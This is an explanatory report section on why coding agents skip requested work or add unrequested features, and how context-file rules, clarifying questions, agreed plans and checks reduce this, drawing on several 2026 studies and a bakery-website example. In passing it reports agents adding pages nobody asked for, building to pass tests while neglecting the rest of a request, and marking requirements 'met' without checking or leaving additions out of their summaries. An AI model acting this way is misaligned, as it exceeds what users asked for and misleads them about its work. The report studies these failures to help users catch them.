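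All of these checks concern items on a list of requirements or rules. No judge in the four benchmarks has to trace every delivered item back to the request, so there is no comparable evidence on how reliably a model can spot an addition that no rule forbids. Until someone tests this, a person should review at least a sample of the traces.

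## What reduces omissions and additions

Users can try to prevent omissions and additions before the agent starts building, through written instructions, questions and an agreed list of requirements, or catch them afterwards by checking the result. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but most tests count only omissions or only additions, so a remedy that seems to reduce one may have increased the other.

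### Standing instructions in a context file

A developer who keeps getting unrequested pages can write "ask before adding a page" in AGENTS.md, and the harness will include that rule in every session. This takes almost no effort, but it only helps if the agent follows the rule.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked how often agents follow the instructions in context files in real projects. They matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 projects. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Of these, 6,552 were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave a visible trace in the changed files. An instruction to run a linter, a program that checks code for style problems, doesn't meet the last condition because the changed files don't show whether the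 agent ran it.

Another model then wrote a small checking script for each instruction. The researchers kept a script only if it passed at least two test cases and an independently generated script largely agreed with it. In the end, 2,053 instructions had both a script and at least one relevant commit.

The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate close to that. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. This split is partly due to small samples, since the median instruction had three relevant commits and more than a quarter had just one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%.

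The small number of commits per instruction can't fully explain this pattern. If agents followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were always or never followed.

Faulty scripts probably explain some of the rest. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and judged that only 71.3% checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement, which would make the script fail nearly every commit. The bakery agent may have made the same mistake with the three sample addresses. Other scripts are too lenient. Of all the scripts the researchers kept, 62.3% report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant. Voria and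 colleagues filtered out irrelevant commits, but some may have slipped through. If a script is wrong in the same way every time, agents appear to always or never follow the instruction, so the real split is likely less sharp.

Agents followed instructions about implementation details (63.6%) more often than instructions about testing (49.2%). Copilot's average rate of following instructions was 66.0% and Claude Code's was 52.2%, but they worked in different projects with different files, so this doesn't show that Copilot is better at following them.

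Developers can benefit from testing a new instruction on two or three tasks. If the agent ignores the instruction each time, it will probably continue to, so the developer should reword the instruction or replace it with an automatic check.

The study doesn't separate rules that require something from rules that forbid something, so it can't show whether context files are better at preventing omissions or additions. It also can't show how many of the commits would have complied without the file.

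### Rules that go against an agent's habits

An agent that never adds newsletter forms will obey a rule against them by coincidence. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish such coincidences from obedience. The researchers gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules in places such as the system prompt, a context file and the user's message. They also ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what models did without it, and counted a behaviour as the default if at least five of nine models showed it. For the other rules, they relied on earlier labels, some of unknown origin.

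The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules overall. Every model did worse on rules that opposed the default behaviour, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This matters because users mostly write rules to change what an agent already does. Still, the gap is modest, and the best model followed 78.6% of these rules.

Huang and colleagues also offer a rare comparison of omissions and additions. Agents broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of the rules that forbade an action or set a maximum. Rules of the first kind accounted for 77.1% of all failures, mainly because the tasks contained more than three times as many of them. So when written rules cover both omissions and additions, agents seem to make the two errors at similar rates. These figures don't count additions that no rule forbids, however, and most of the bakery's additions would fall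 in that group.

A judge model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When a different model judged a sample again, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. The three-point difference between the directions is too small to mean much when the judges disagree this often.

### Where to put an instruction

In a separate pilot, Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in two places and recorded which one the agent followed. They tested nine older models on four pairs of style rules, and swapped the positions of each pair so that a preference for one rule couldn't determine the result. The system prompt, the context file and the user's message tied for the most influence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions, which explain how to do a particular kind of job.

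According to this result, a user who types "one page only" can't rely on overruling a context file that requires an "About" page. In OctoBench's conflict tasks, however, every model usually followed the user over the context file. Both experiments are small, and they use different conflicts. Only six of the nine models in the pilot individually showed the full order, so there may be no general ranking.

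It is safer to remove the contradiction. If an important limit appears only in a skill description, the developer should also put it in the context file or the request. Still, in the main tasks, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions, slightly more than the 73.6% they followed in system prompts, although the two places held different rules.

### A prompt against over-engineering

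Some prompts try to restrain the agent's coding style. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested one such prompt on 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and extends its own earlier code without seeing the tests.

The baseline prompt only tells the agent to solve the specification. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to keep to a minimum, including abnormal defensive checks, trivial wrappers (functions that do little except call another function) and comments that a human wouldn't write. From the second stage on, it also limits the scope with the line "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below."

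The researchers measured two kinds of poor code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with many branches. Both range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Model | Verbosity, baseline → anti-slop | Erosion, baseline → anti-slop | Stages that passed every test, baseline → anti-slop |
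|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The code became much leaner, but GPT-5.5 fully passed only 18 stages instead of 29. GPT-5.4 fully passed three fewer stages, which could easily be chance, since Orlanski and colleagues list only one run for each model and prompt. All three models' pass rates also fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows.

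One possible reason is that the hidden tests include error handling, and an agent told to avoid defensive checks may leave out some that the program needs. This is a guess, because the results aren't broken down by prompt.

The anti-slop prompt and a planning prompt from the same study raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average. Neither prompt generally stopped the code from getting worse as the agent extended it, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish with the anti-slop prompt.

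These measures also can't detect an unrequested feature, because a neatly written newsletter form would leave verbosity and erosion low. The experiment therefore supports using such a prompt to get simpler code, at some risk to correctness, but it isn't evidence that the scope line prevents unrequested features.

The instruction to preserve existing code worked better in small repairs, where it reduced excess edits without lowering the pass rate. When instructions don't work well enough, developers can also train the agent to make minimal edits or give it restricted tools such as CODE-KIT's.

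### Questions before building

Asking the user questions can reduce both omissions and additions. One question about the three sample addresses would have prevented the three extra pages on the bakery owner's site, and a question about something the owner forgot to mention might have prevented an omission. However, the best experiment on such questions measures only whether the required work succeeds.

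*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and interviews a simulated client, a model that has the complete requirements but reveals only what the agent asks about. The agent chooses when to end the interview, then builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

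The researchers compared three conditions for two models:

| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The agents, tasks and tests were the same in each condition, so this is good evidence that the missing information caused many of the failures. But asking about features probably accounts for only part of the rise from 6% to 49%, because some of the missing details concern how to start the program and what form its input and output take. An agent that guesses those wrong can fail the tests even if it builds the right features.

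The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical interview, the simulated client had fully stated only 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. A human client might volunteer more, or might give worse answers. The simulated client had the full requirements, but at least 300 of its 4,418 first-draft answers were wrong. A separate reviewer, running the same model as the client, checked every draft and caught most of these errors before the agent saw them.

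Letting agents keep asking questions after they started coding lowered Luna's pass rate from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. In FeatureLoop, however, agents did better when they received requirements in stages. This may be because FeatureLoop's user supplied each new requirement, while an agent that asks its own questions has to notice what it doesn't know. It may also have written a lot of code based on a wrong assumption by the time it asks.

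### Understanding a requirement and building it

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents had understood the client. After each interview, a separate copy of the agent answered questions about the requirements, 512 in all. This copy built nothing, so the agent that did the building couldn't pick up hints from the questions.

Across nine models, the code passed the relevant tests for 86.3% to 91.3% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, and for 33.9% to 68.4% of those it had explained incorrectly. This association doesn't prove that better understanding led to better code, because a simple requirement is easier both to explain and to build.

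An agent can also explain a requirement correctly and then fail to meet it, which happened with 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered that the program should report an error for malformed historical data but accept an empty history. Its code first converted any input into a list, so an invalid empty input became a valid empty list and the program reported no error. More questions wouldn't have helped, because Luna had already answered correctly.

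The acceptance tests don't penalise unrequested features, and the researchers left out design-oriented jobs that are hard to test objectively. The results may therefore not apply to details like the bakery's fade-in.

### When a question costs more than a wrong guess

Each question takes some of the user's time, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. It is worth asking when

chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

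Suppose the agent estimates a 40% chance that the bakery's three addresses are only samples. If it builds the pages and is wrong, the owner spends 30 minutes finding and removing them. Guessing therefore takes an expected 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes of the owner's time, while answering a question would take two minutes.

An agent should choose the exact shade of a button without asking. It may have an even chance of choosing one that the owner dislikes, but changing the shade takes a minute, so guessing adds half a minute of work on average.

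Whether the agent should stop to ask can depend on how long it would wait for a reply. If the owner starts the agent in the evening and goes to bed, stopping to ask about the addresses could delay the whole site until morning. The agent could instead build the parts that don't depend on the answer, put the question in its report, and leave out the pages, since they are easy to add the next day.

The harm from a wrong guess also depends on whether anyone will notice it. The owner will see a garish button at once, but might not find an invented founding year until a customer points it out. When a wrong guess would be hard to notice or hard to reverse, as with deleting files, the agent should ask even if it is fairly confident.

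The formula's obvious weakness is that the agent has to estimate the chance of being wrong. An agent that reads the sample addresses as requirements may see no ambiguity, so it puts the chance near zero and never asks. In the small test with the "expedite" ticket, agents sometimes guessed even though the prompt told them to ask.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions. Li and colleagues told their agents to prefer one topic per message and to use each answer to choose the next question, which suits a client who is available for a conversation. A busy owner may prefer five questions in one message, even if the agent then can't follow up on the answers as well.

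The beginning of a project also seems to be the natural time for this. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

### Agreeing on a list before coding

Before writing any code, an agent can turn the request into a list of requirements and planned work and ask the user to approve it. In the bakery case, the plan might include the line "About page: history of the bakery". The owner can cross that line out in a few seconds, before the agent writes the page.

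Omissions are harder to find this way, because the owner has to notice a line that isn't there. The agent can help by copying every requirement from the brief into one column and writing the planned work beside it. If it has no plan for the fade-in, the cell next to "cards fade in on scroll" will be empty. The agent should also list the planned pages, forms and packages separately, so that any without a matching requirement stand out too.

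The owner can't sensibly approve every detail of a plan. Most bakers don't know what a viewport tag is, and a long plan full of such terms encourages people to click "approve" without reading. That would make matters worse, because the agent could then treat the "About" page as something the owner had requested.

There is little controlled evidence on this remedy. In the closest study, by Li and colleagues, giving agents complete requirements raised the pass rate by 26 points for Luna and 32 for Flash compared with interviews. This shows the value of a complete list, but nobody in the experiment had to write the list with the agent or correct it.

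Orlanski and colleagues tested a planning prompt with instructions to plan before coding, write a simple solution, cover all edge cases and then improve the code. With this prompt, core test results rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the three models, but the share of stages that passed every test fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points. The prompt also contains many of the anti-slop style rules, so these results don't show the effect of planning alone.

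It isn't a test of agreement either, because nobody reviewed the plans. Review may be the important difference, because an agent that misreads the brief will repeat the misreading in its private plan, and a user is the person most likely to spot it. Researchers could test this by having a user correct the plan in half of the runs, then counting omissions and additions in the finished software.

### Checks during and after the work

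An agent can know a requirement and still fail to meet it, as Luna did, so instructions and plans need some kind of check. Reports of what was failing helped agents in FeatureLoop. But agents can start building to pass the tests and neglect the rest of the request, so the checks have to cover more than a few requirements that are easy to check.

Developers can turn some standing instructions into automatic checks. Voria and colleagues obtained a script for 62.9% of the instructions that seemed checkable. If 71.3% of those scripts were sound, roughly 45% of those instructions got a reliable check. They used a fairly small model to write the scripts, and a stronger one might do better. The success rate was higher for instructions about configuration (75.6%) than for those about security (48.5%), where a missed violation could do more harm. Someone should read each script before relying on it,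 especially to check that it hasn't turned an example into a rule.

Some requirements, such as a fade-in, also need to be checked in a browser. Models are poor at noticing what is missing, so the check should list each requirement and record what happened for each one.

Finding additions requires tracing each item in the finished project back to a requirement. The trace shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary, which may leave out the additions the owner wants to know about. Tracing takes little work on a small site, but a large project may produce hundreds of items, most of them harmless supporting files.

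A second model can review the finished site against the brief in a fresh session, without seeing the first agent's report. Requiring it to cite a line in the brief for every complaint should filter out proposals for unrequested features, such as a photo gallery.

The agent should also deal with the additions before the final check of the ten requirements, or run that check again afterwards. Removing an addition can break a requirement that the site met before. For example, the agent might remove the three extra pages from the bakery site but leave links to them in the navigation bar.

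### The bakery brief, rewritten

The brief below applies several of these remedies to the bakery site. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a prompt.

> Build a one-page website for the bakery. It must meet these ten requirements:
>
> 1. Use the attached heading text, word for word.
> 2. Put the attached photograph at the top of the page.
> 3. Keep the navigation bar in view while the visitor scrolls. Its links jump to parts of this page.
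> 4. Show the menu in three columns.
> 5. On screens narrower than 600 pixels, show it in one column.
> 6. Keep lines of text to 65 characters or fewer.
> 7. Fade in each menu card as the visitor scrolls to it.
> 8. When the pointer moves over a button, change its colour over 200 milliseconds.
> 9. Show the attached opening hours.
> 10. Include a link for sending the bakery an email.
>
> We write web addresses in lower case with no file extension, such as /menu, /about and /blog. These examples only show the format, so do not build those pages.
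>
> Do not add other pages, sections, forms or outside packages. You may add small supporting pieces if one of the ten items cannot work without them.
>
> If two instructions conflict, or if you can't meet a requirement within these limits, send me all your questions in one message before you build. Decide small matters of style yourself.
>
> When you finish, list all ten items by number. Mark each one "met", "not met" or "not checked", and tell me how you checked it. Then list everything else you added, and name the item that needs each addition.

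Numbering the requirements makes it easier to compare the brief with the plan and the final report. The note about addresses now includes the purpose of the examples. The third requirement gives the links a destination, which removes the strongest reason to build the pages.

The sentence about supporting pieces is meant to protect implied requirements. Without it, an agent that took the limits literally could leave out the viewport tag, and the one-column menu would fail on a phone. But an agent could abuse the exception by arguing that the email link needs a contact form. The owner would at least see the form and its weak justification in the final list.

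The final report is the least dependable part. Models tend to lose track of instructions that apply at the end of a long job, and an agent can mark a requirement "met" without checking it. Asking how the agent checked gives the owner a specific claim to verify, such as "I scrolled to the menu and the cards faded in", which is easier to compare with the page than "the site is complete".

The brief is also longer than the original, and an owner may not think of all these limits. However, the owner could put most of the text after the ten requirements into a context file and reuse it for the next project.

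### When one remedy undoes another

An instruction to "do everything needed" can invite additions, because the agent has to decide what is needed. It may add a privacy notice, a cookie banner and a page for each loaf to a bakery's website. An instruction to "do only this" can lead to omissions. The agent may build an email form that shows no error message when the address is wrong, because the owner never mentioned one.

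Researchers can only see this trade-off if they measure both directions, and few of them do.

| Study or experiment | Missing or failed work | Unrequested work |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, when a rule demands it | Only when a rule forbids it |
| FixedBench | Yes, as necessary repairs that agents skipped | Yes, as needless edits |
| Preservation instruction | Yes, as failed repairs | Yes, as excess edits |
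| Orlanski and colleagues | Yes, as failed tests | No, only redundant or overly complex code |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, as failed tests | No |
| Voria and colleagues | Combined with other violations | Combined with other violations |

Of these, only FixedBench and the preservation experiment changed an instruction and measured the effect on both additions and omissions. Both instructions reduced unrequested edits, but only FixedBench's, which allowed agents to leave the code unchanged, also made them skip more necessary repairs.

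The wording may explain the difference. An agent told to "keep as much of the original code as possible" still has to fix the bug, but an agent allowed to change nothing can finish without fixing it. If this explanation is right, "build one page" is a fairly safe limit, because the agent still has to meet all ten requirements on that page.

The words "not met" in the rewritten brief are riskier. They let the agent report an omission honestly, but they also let it give up on the fade-in and still follow the instructions. The owner could reduce that risk by asking the agent to explain why it fell short and what it tried.
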